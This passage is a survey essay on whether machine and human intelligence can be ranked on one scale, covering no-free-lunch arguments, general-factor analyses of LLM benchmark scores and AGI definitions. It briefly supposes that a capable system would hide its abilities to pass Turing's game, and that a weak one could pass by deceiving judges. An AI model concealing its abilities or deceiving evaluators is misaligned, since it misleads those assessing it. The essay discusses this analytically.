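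Chilson and Schwitzgebel then question whether there is anything for the line to measure. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group this ability with solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thought. This argument depends partly on test scores, because the weight given to each ability matters less if a system's abilities tend to rise and fall together.

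Their main argument is that there is no correct way to list the vast number of possible goals and environments, let alone weight them. Suppose someone divides thinking into types of task, gives each a weight and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that another model, about as plausible, will always give a very different result.

Equal weights do not solve this, because the ranking still depends on how someone divides up the tasks. In the chess and translation example, equal weights put B ahead of A by 0.60 to 0.55. If someone splits chess into openings and endgames, and each system scores the same on both as it did on chess, then equal weights for the three tasks put A ahead by 0.67 to 0.57.

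This argument works against an exact score, but "always" is too strong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". When nearly every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer, that answer isn't arbitrary, even if the exact score is. The argument is strongest when each side has large advantages over the other, as with a person and an AI whose abilities are very uneven.

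### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls chatbots and other AI systems with a jagged profile "savant" systems. She contrasts them with "strict AGI", a system whose behaviour on ordinary mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. To turn a chatbot into strict AGI, developers would have to make it worse at the things it does best. AI might therefore go from savant systems to superintelligence without a humanlike stage in between, which could surprise people who expect that stage as a warning.

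The danger is real even if there is a single scale, because a machine could reach the human level overall with a very unhuman mix of abilities. Similarly, every hiker who reaches a summit passes three-quarters of its height, but hikers can take different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this comparison, but they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

The term "savant" comes from savant syndrome, a concept that many autistic people find deeply problematic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead distinguish familiar intelligence, which works and behaves as "ours" does, from strange intelligence, which does not. The difference is one of degree and depends on who "we" are. To most people, a dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either. Strangeness is separate from ability, so a system can become much more capable and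 remain just as strange.

Whether one scale can rank all intelligences affects how people should interpret an AI's mistakes. Researchers can change a picture in ways that are invisible to people but make an image-recognition program name the wrong object. Some critics concluded that such programs had not really learned what the objects were. On a single scale, a mistake that no child would make suggests that the program is less intelligent than a child. If abilities can vary separately, the mistake shows only a blind spot, like those that optical illusions reveal in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs responded consistently to features of the images that people cannot see.

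Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but as with a bar exam, a high score doesn't show that they have the other abilities that may go with it in people. Neither one impressive result nor one bizarre failure is enough to settle whether a system has general intelligence.

Developers could abuse this advice by dismissing every failure as merely strange. To prevent that, testers need to check whether a model that fails at one task also fails at related ones. A model that misreads a clock face but reads every other instrument correctly has a small gap. If it also misreads gauges, maps and charts, it lacks an ability that many tasks require and is less general than it seemed. Even a small gap can make a system unfit for a job that depends on the missing skill.

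Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture. A different architecture is a reason to expect different weak points, but it isn't enough to support this prediction, because a machine's weakest ability could still be better than any person's. Chess programs, for example, work very differently from grandmasters and still beat them.

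### Kelly's animals

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) went further, arguing that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asked readers to imagine lining up eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Scientists have many measures of particular kinds of animal cognition, but no single measure that would rank these animals. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond a person's ability, but it is much worse than people at other things. A commentary in The New Atlantis endorsing Kelly's essay adds that dogs notice human gestures and tones of voice that chimpanzees miss, but cannot use tools as crows can.

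The animal examples show only that some pairs of minds have no clear order. A creature that remembered where more acorns were buried than a squirrel does, and also outdid people at everything people do, would be smarter than both in an ordinary sense.

Kelly doubts that anyone could build such a creature. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. He compares this with physical machines, which as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, though no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, which could turn out true or false, so it is hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

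The prediction is also less secure than it looks, because trade-offs apply most clearly to designs with the same resources. A modern phone takes better pictures than an early digital camera and calculates faster than an old pocket calculator, because it has much more computing power than either. To prove that no machine can surpass people in every ability, Kelly would have to show that trade-offs still limit a machine with far more speed, memory and energy than a brain.

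### No free lunch

A mathematical argument similar to Kelly's is based on the no-free-lunch theorems in computer science. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that David Wolpert proved in 1996. It concerns programs that learn from labelled examples to sort things into two classes. If every possible labelling is equally likely, every such program averages 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen.

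Suppose a learner knows which of two classes each of nine objects belongs to and has to guess the class of a tenth. For every labelling that fits the nine and puts the tenth in one class, another fits the nine and puts it in the other. Any guess is therefore right in exactly half of the labellings that fit. If all labellings were equally likely, every learner would have the same average success, so nobody could rank them by it.

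In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue against definitions of general intelligence that cover every computable task, including Legg and Hutter's. They add that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will outperform it. They also deny that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards.

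Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but the fraction may include most of the problems people want to solve.

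The main reply to the theorem is that real tasks are not spread evenly over all possibilities. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that if all labellings are equally likely, training examples provide no evidence about new cases. Real data have patterns, so they can be compressed, whereas at most 1 in 512 random strings of digits has a description 10 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets compress far better than random ones.

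They also tested whether a learner can use such patterns outside the field it was designed for. They took tables of data on topics like airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks learned patterns that carried over to new cases, even though the tables looked nothing like photographs. This is evidence against the claim that every kind of problem needs its own specialist. It also weakens the argument about finite energy, because what a system learns on one task can help it with others.

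Legg and Hutter can make the same reply, since their score does not weight environments equally. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint worked out exactly when all methods of searching for the best option perform equally well, and concluded that problems of practical interest are unlikely to meet those conditions. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) gave simpler search problems more weight, as the Legg–Hutter score does with environments. They found that some methods then did better than others, but no method that a computer could run did much better than random search. Large differences between search methods in practice probably depend on patterns in the problems that are more specific than simplicity.

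### Exact rankings and partial ones

A ranking does not always need weights. Suppose a system C scores 0.95 at chess and 0.8 at translation. It beats both A and B at each task, so it ranks above them with any weights. Comparing systems task by task gives a partial ranking, because it leaves A and B unordered.

The objections about reference machines and rival models rely on pairs like A and B, as do Kelly's animal examples. They rule out an exact ranking of all minds, because somebody has to choose the weights, but they don't affect C's lead. To rule out any ranking at all, a critic would have to show that no system ever outperforms another in every respect.

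Leike and Hutter proved this for the set of all computable environments. For any two agents that would at some point choose different actions, one environment gives the maximum reward forever after the first agent's choice and nothing after the second's, and another environment does the reverse. Each agent therefore beats the other in one of them. This leaves realists with an awkward choice between weighting the tasks and selecting which ones to count. However, the proof depends on environments that reward an arbitrary action, and few people would include those in a list of tasks worth doing. On a list without them, one system can still outperform another on every task.

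Sometimes one system can rank above another even without such a list. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument about machines that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such machine, there is a sequence it never learns, such as one in which each digit is the opposite of what the machine predicts. But a better machine can be built, which predicts that sequence until a digit differs from it, and from then on makes the same predictions as the old machine. The new machine learns that sequence as well as every sequence the old one could learn, but it can be improved in the same way, so no machine is the best.

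Strong pluralism would also rule out any ranking, because it implies that different kinds of system never face the same problem. That is hard to maintain for people and AI systems, since they play chess against each other and translate the same documents. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that all learners would perform equally well, but only in a world where past cases are no guide to new ones.

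A partial ranking is enough for some definitions of superintelligence. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at all intellectual activities, as C surpasses A and B at both tasks, so even a mild pluralist can accept his definition. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" requires a little more, because someone has to decide which domains count and which exceptions are small enough to ignore. Human-level AGI is harder to define with a partial ranking. If a machine is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, anyone who calls it equal to a person overall has to decide how much each task counts, and should state those weights.

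## Testing whether AI abilities rise and fall together

The weights given to different tasks affect how two systems rank only when each system is better at something, as when one is better at chess and the other at translation. If systems that did better at one task nearly always did better at the rest, such pairs would be rare and the choice of weights would hardly matter. Researchers can check this by giving many systems the same tests and calculating how the scores correlate. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise together in a straight line, 0 means no such link, and a negative value means systems that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

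*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities. Each benchmark could measure a separate, unrelated ability, or a single hidden ability could account for everything the benchmarks have in common. Psychologists have argued over similar possibilities in people for more than a century.

### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's dice

The English psychologist Charles Spearman began the argument with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He studied small groups of schoolchildren and adults, and found that those who did well on one measure tended to do well on others. He explained this with a general factor. In his theory, a pupil's grade in any subject is the sum of this general ability, an ability specific to that subject, and chance. Because the specific abilities are unrelated to each other, only the general one can make the grades correlate.

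The theory predicts that grades in English and mathematics will be unrelated among pupils with the same general ability. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), a critical essay, explains that this was nearly true of Spearman's own data but failed in larger and more varied samples. Psychologists responded by adding smaller factors for groups of similar tests, and most kept a general factor above them.

Godfrey Thomson attacked the inference itself. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, imitated a class of 36 boys taking ten tests by throwing dice. For each imaginary boy, he and his students threw 145 dice, and a boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to it. Of these dice, 109 counted towards one test only. The other 36 counted towards several, but none towards more than five of the ten, so nothing ran through all the tests. Two tests correlate to the extent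 that they share dice:

correlation = (shared dice) / √(dice in one test × dice in the other)

For example, a test with 20 dice and a test with 21 had five dice in common, which gives an expected correlation of 5/√420, or about 0.24. After 5,220 throws, the scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor.

Thomson's dice stand for many small abilities. Each test draws on a sample of them, and tests correlate because the samples overlap. Thomson claimed only that the correlations could not show whether general ability exists. Later psychologists suggested that tests might also correlate because separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops.

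AI benchmarks might share "dice" in the form of basic skills. A science exam and a set of word problems both require a model to read English, do some arithmetic and give its answer in the right format. A developer who improves any of a model's skills in these areas will raise both scores.

### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis replaces many scores with a few combined ones that keep as much as possible of the differences between systems. The researcher first rescales every test to the same average and spread, so that a test marked out of 1,000 doesn't outweigh one marked out of 10. The first component is the weighted total of the rescaled scores that spreads the systems out most. Each later component is the weighted total that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

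*g, a Statistical Myth* gives an example with ten facts about different car models. The leading component is roughly size. Cars that score high on it are longer, heavier and more powerful, and get fewer miles per gallon. Another component separates sports cars from minivans, and the two together capture 83% of the variance, a statistical measure of spread. "Size" is a convenient summary of the measurements, and finding it did not reveal a hidden cause that makes cars longer and less fuel-efficient.

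When all the tests correlate equally, the first component's share takes one line to work out. Each of *K* rescaled tests has a variance of 1, so the total is *K*. If every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component weights all the tests equally and has a variance of 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. Its share is therefore

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With four tests and a correlation of 0.90, this share is (1 + 3 × 0.90)/4, or 92.5%. With no correlation it is 25%, because each test then accounts for a quarter of the variance. A correlation of 0.5 gives a share of 75% with two tests but only 54% with twelve, so a percentage means little without the number of tests.

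It is also less impressive than it sounds for one factor to capture a large share of the variance. Whenever all the correlations are positive, every test contributes positively to the first component, whatever caused the correlations. *g, a Statistical Myth* generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor captured 47% of the variance on average. The choice of tests can raise the share further. In one of these examples, dropping the worst-fitting test raised it from 56% to 68%.

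### Krakauer's study of 39 models

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to language models and asked how the result changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, from GPT-2 to Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the table is empty, because companies stop reporting old tests and nobody ran the new ones on old models. Krakauer reports that 42% of the cells are filled, although his count of 246 out of 546 is 45%.

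All 28 correlations he could calculate reliably, among eight benchmarks, were positive, and they averaged 0.82. For the main analysis he used the 19 models that had scores on all of five benchmarks: MMLU (broad knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions). The first component gave the five almost equal weight and captured 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people.

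Much of this correlation could come from models improving over time. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and shoe size correlate strongly because both increase with age. Later models are likewise better at nearly everything, and release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it. All ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance. Models that were above the trend on one benchmark therefore tended to be above it on the others.

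Krakauer also analysed the models in four periods. For this he left out GPQA Diamond and used the 22 models with scores on all four remaining benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share if all correlations were equal | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
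| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

The formula matches the reported share in every period except the last, when an average correlation of 0.43 gives (1 + 3 × 0.43)/4, or 57%, while Krakauer reports 64%. The figures differ because the correlations are unequal. An equally weighted total would capture 57%, but the first component can give more weight to tests that correlate strongly with one another, so it captures at least as much. Suppose that three tests correlate at 0.8 with one another and at 0.06 with a fourth. The average is again 0.43, but the first component gives more weight to the first three tests and captures about 65%.

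Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories taking different approaches. Until early 2024, they mostly trained larger networks on more data, which improved every skill together. They then began to specialise, for instance in models that work through long chains of reasoning before answering. In the last period, the second component separates competition mathematics and hard science from broad recall.

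### How much the fall shows

The 64% comes from four models, which is too few to support a conclusion. To test whether chance could explain a component, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times and compared the real component with those from the shuffled scores. The first component passed in every analysis he could test, and a second component passed in none. He could not run the test on the last period, because it has as many benchmarks as models, and he calls its two-factor structure descriptive.

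The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better supported, and adding GPQA Diamond makes it slightly larger (92% to 77%, with seven models in each period). A separate test for a change in the trend pointed to early 2024, but it used overlapping sets of models, and Krakauer warns that it may show a break where the trend is gradual.

Even a real fall may be partly due to saturated benchmarks rather than specialisation. By late 2024, the best models scored close to the maximum on several of these older benchmarks. When every model scores between 90% and 95%, many of the remaining differences are due to luck or faulty questions, and such differences don't correlate even if the underlying abilities do. Krakauer acknowledges that saturation makes a benchmark useless for this kind of analysis.

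Other influences push the correlations up. Models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text. Companies also know which benchmarks people will look at, and one that prepares its model for all of them will raise all the scores together, even if the model gains little ability beyond the tests. By contrast, nobody designed human test-takers to pass the exam. Because some influences raise the figure and others lower it, neither the 92% nor the later decline measures how unified the models' abilities are.

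Krakauer offers two further signs of specialisation, and both are weaker than they look. After removing the first component from the five-benchmark data, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and inferred that progress on some skills hinders others. But the first component is close to a plain average of the five scores, so removing it leaves roughly each score's distance from the model's own average. A model above that average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, even if no skill hinders another. The individual correlations are more informative, because competition mathematics still correlated with hard science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests clusters of related skills beneath the general component.

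He also reports that the first component rotated by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, arrived. A rotation that small barely changes the weights, so the old and new versions would rank models in almost the same way, but he interprets it as a change in what general intelligence means for these systems.

### Larger samples and newer tests

A bigger study supports the general component but could not test the decline, because it did not follow models over time. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (published in *Intelligence* in 2024), started with 3,862 models from a public website. Many were slight variations on one another, and counting them separately could have inflated the correlations, so they cut the sample to 591. They used twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. The average correlation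 between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

This 66% and Krakauer's 77% measure different things, though he treats them as comparable. Principal component analysis redescribes all the variance in the scores, including variance specific to one test. Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, which assumes that hidden variables produce the correlations and leaves each test some variance of its own. Their model also had a separate factor for knowledge and reading. By the formula above, the first component of twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.73 would explain about 75% of the variance, close to Krakauer's figure.

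Ilić and Gignac suggest that the correlations are higher than in people partly because a model does not get tired, so it can answer hundreds of questions per test, and longer tests contain less random error. The average correlation fell to 0.63 on the tests with 52 or fewer questions. The tests were also rather alike, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. They therefore leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill gained by learning the material.

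Size is another possible source of the general factor. In the same study, the factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (the adjustable settings inside a network). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined 19 language and reasoning tasks and found that one factor explained 72% of their shared variance. Kearns argues that this factor mostly stands in for size. When he removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still clearly positive and about the human level.

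Kearns's preferred model includes size and allows scores to rise along an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top and bottom. It yields two factors, at 41% and 36%, instead of one dominant factor. Size does not seem to cause the split, because a version with the curve but without size gave 41% and 37%. The number of large factors can therefore depend on how a researcher scales the scores.

All these tests consist of questions with short answers, but companies now sell models as agents that use tools to complete long tasks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard that includes such tasks. One organisation runs every model on the leaderboard in the same harness, which removes a source of error that affects scores collected from company reports. Zhu had complete results on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular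 reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or agent tasks, including GDPval (professional assignments) and Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs).

The first component captured 79% of the variance. If working as an agent were a separate ability, the four work benchmarks should have formed their own factor, but they did not meet the rule Zhu had set in advance for identifying one. Adjusting for release date lowered the leading factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error on this change ranges from a 5-point increase to a 33-point drop, so there may have been no real drop.

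Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For the work benchmarks, a model's average score on the others explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This gain is small but larger than chance would produce, and it appeared for most of the other benchmarks too. With another family of prediction methods, the average predicted better than the three factors, but these methods were less accurate overall. A model's average therefore gives a buyer most, but not all, of the information in the leaderboard.

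Other recent analyses also find a large common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its scores come from the same organisation as Zhu's, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to the leading factor and keeps two smaller ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on one scale across benchmarks, describes an analysis by Burnham whose second component was "Claudiness", a mixture of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics common in Anthropic's Claude models.

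Models' scores are less closely correlated on tests from the psychology laboratory. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 tasks that psychologists use on people, such as repeating digits backwards, ignoring distractions and judging one's own confidence. The first component captured only 39% of the variation in scores, or 27% after an adjustment for model size. By the formula, 39% on 13 tests means an average correlation of at most about 0.34, which is lower than in people. The sample contained no closed models, so the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might behave differently. Even so, the result suggests that the shares of 70% to 90% depend a good deal on the choice of tests. The popular benchmarks mostly test knowledge and problem-solving, which developers work on at the same time.

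### What a general factor leaves open

In psychology, "general" refers to the correlations between abilities, not to a level of ability. A group of very weak models can have a strong general factor if the models that are better at one task also tend to be better at the others. Gignac has proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean these correlations, which is very different from what companies mean when they promise AGI. Under Gignac's definition, AGI could exist at any level of performance.

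A strong general factor also does not mean that any model is equally good at everything. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics, and 10, 12 and 14 on reading clocks. The correlation is exactly 1 and one component explains all the variation, yet every model is much better at mathematics than at reading clocks. The analysis cannot detect this gap because it first rescales every test to the same average. The general factor can therefore be strong even when models have uneven abilities, as long as their strengths and weaknesses are much the same.

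The factor is also poor evidence for intelligence realism. Thomson's objection applies to machines as much as to people. A larger network, for example, has room for more facts and more separate skills, so its scores could rise on every test without any one mechanism behind them. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers can measure generality directly, as performance over a wide range of tasks, without assuming a hidden capacity that produces it. A realist can correctly answer that one capacity would also explain the correlations, but the correlations do not show which account is right. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the models or change one ability and see which others change.

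Finally, a general factor among models would not make them like people. The Stroop task asks for a colour in the presence of a distracting colour word. In Hou and colleagues' study, when the word conflicted with the colour, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% in people and from 93% to 56% in models. Scores on the Stroop task and on repeating digits correlated at 0.44 among models but at only 0.06 among people.

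Nearly all the percentages in these studies describe how models differ from one another. On the popular benchmarks, a model that beats another on one test usually beats it on the rest, so how the tests are weighted seldom changes which of the two ranks higher. The weighting matters more on a scale meant to include both models and people, because a model may be far ahead of a person on one test and far behind on the next.

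## Choosing a yardstick for AGI and turning it into a score

A definition of AGI has to put machines and people on one scale, even though their strengths differ widely. Whoever writes it must decide whom to compare the machine with, which tasks to use, how much each task counts and what score qualifies as AGI. The choice of comparison group alone can reverse the result. A program that translates clumsily from Finnish into Korean beats almost all adults, who can't do it at all, but it may lose to every professional who can.

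Most definitions of AGI require a machine to do one of four things: pass for a person, do people's jobs, match people across a wide range of tasks, or learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described an "imitation game", in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge can ask about anything, so nobody has to list tasks or decide how much each one counts. The game also avoids the argument over whether machines can think. In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, which is easier to measure and matters more for its effects.

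In Turing's imitation game, the judge makes the choices that the definition leaves out. Chollet (2019) objects in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the game relies on unreliable judges who have no clear definition or procedure. He thinks Turing meant it mainly as a device in a philosophical argument. Morris and colleagues add that in practice the game often shows how easy people are to fool, and that language models already pass some versions of it.

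The game also penalises ability. A machine that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would give itself away, so a very capable system would have to hide what it can do to pass. A weak system can also pass by deceiving a careless judge, so both passing and failing are poor evidence of how capable a system is.

### Doing people's jobs

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of jobs it can do measures its progress. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both compare machines with the people who do the work. Under OpenAI's definition, each task can also be weighted by what people will pay for it.

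Morris and colleagues like that the charter's definition doesn't depend on how the machine works and that it uses economic value, which people can measure. Jobs also test things that short exams miss, such as whether a system stays reliable for months.

The main weakness is that pay and intelligence are different things. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, although they can earn money indirectly, through a novel or a well-run company. Conversely, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that a narrow technology like the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The same objection applies to a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI gets $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues welcome the emphasis on a long, realistic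 task, but worry that a system told to pursue only profit may do harm.

Under an economic definition, whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on things other than its abilities. If a law bars software from practising medicine, a system that could replace doctors earns nothing from medicine. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone uses it. This standard is fairer but harder to check, because a company's claim that its system could do a job is weaker evidence than a year of the system doing that job.

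The result also depends on which jobs are counted. The charter's wording doesn't settle whether physical work is included. Morris and colleagues take the fact that OpenAI closed its robotics research in 2021 as a sign that physical work is excluded, but a reader who includes plumbing and nursing will expect AGI much later. The list of jobs also changes over time. In 1800 most work in most countries was farming, so a machine that could only run a farm would have come close to qualifying as AGI.

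### Matching people across many tasks

A definition can list tasks instead of relying on prices. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these may show that a system is not AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is. Developers can easily prepare a system for a short list, and such a list leaves out most of what people do.

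Their own scheme grades systems by how well they perform on most cognitive tasks. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but exclude physical work.

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Ordinary software, or people working through a computer |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
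| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person |

"Skilled" here means having the skill being tested, so Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. They judged the language models of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging overall. Their September 2025 revision still listed Competent AGI as not yet achieved.

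The levels help people who disagree about AGI see where they differ. By this scheme, someone who says the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI means Level 1. Morris and colleagues place Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at Level 2, and the one in OpenAI's charter closer to Level 4.

The scheme is less precise about breadth. It has two categories, narrow and general, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in several steps. "Most cognitive tasks" also has no fixed meaning without a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that clear-cut ratings would need a standard set of tests. As with chess and translation, the result depends on how someone divides the tasks. A system that is Competent at six tasks out of ten qualifies, even if it fails the other four completely. If someone splits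 one of the failed tasks into five, the same system passes only six of 14 and no longer qualifies.

People also lose track of which population the percentiles refer to. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human and equate this with the Competent level, but that level refers to the median skilled adult. The two standards are close for reading a newspaper but far apart for proving a theorem, which the median human can't do. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* defends the skilled-adult standard, arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, so beating a randomly chosen person is not very interesting.

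### Learning new skills

Chollet argues that performance on tasks, however many, doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of a task or supplying unlimited training data. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. They can't infer this from a chess program's play, which mostly reflects the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it.

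He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The measure accounts for the range of tasks, how much each one differs from what the system has encountered before, how much knowledge the system started with (its priors), and how much experience it needed. If two systems with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, they would score equally on a test of skill, but the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's measure. To apply the idea, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require only knowledge close to what people are born with. Several harder versions have followed.

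This definition accounts for a weakness that the others can miss: a system with enough stored skill could do many existing jobs but be helpless when a new one appears. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. A newborn learns quickly but can do almost nothing. People worried about AI's effects on jobs or security care about what it can do now, however much data it needed to learn. Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right measure for anyone who only wants a particular task done.

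The definition is also hard to apply to both people and language models, because it requires quantifying what evolution gave a human baby and how much a model's training text resembled the supposedly new task. A practical compromise is to treat learning as one ability among several. Morris and colleagues include learning among the tasks for general systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues do something similar in the most detailed attempt so far to turn a definition of AGI into a number.

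### A score built from ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI system as AGI if it has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each. They choose the abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical studies of human test scores. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities for machines and give each 10 points, so a system with full marks scores 100% and counts as AGI.

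| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
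| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the shape that does not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points: 2 for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 missed 2 of the 4 induction points and the adaptation point. In memory retrieval, both models earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. One question testing for invented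 facts asks which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, although he never fought there.

The two models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they kept nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and say it may be the most significant obstacle to AGI.

GPT-5's 57% is a share of the available points, though it is easy to misread as a percentile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing frameworks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything the tests cover, which is more than a college degree implies.

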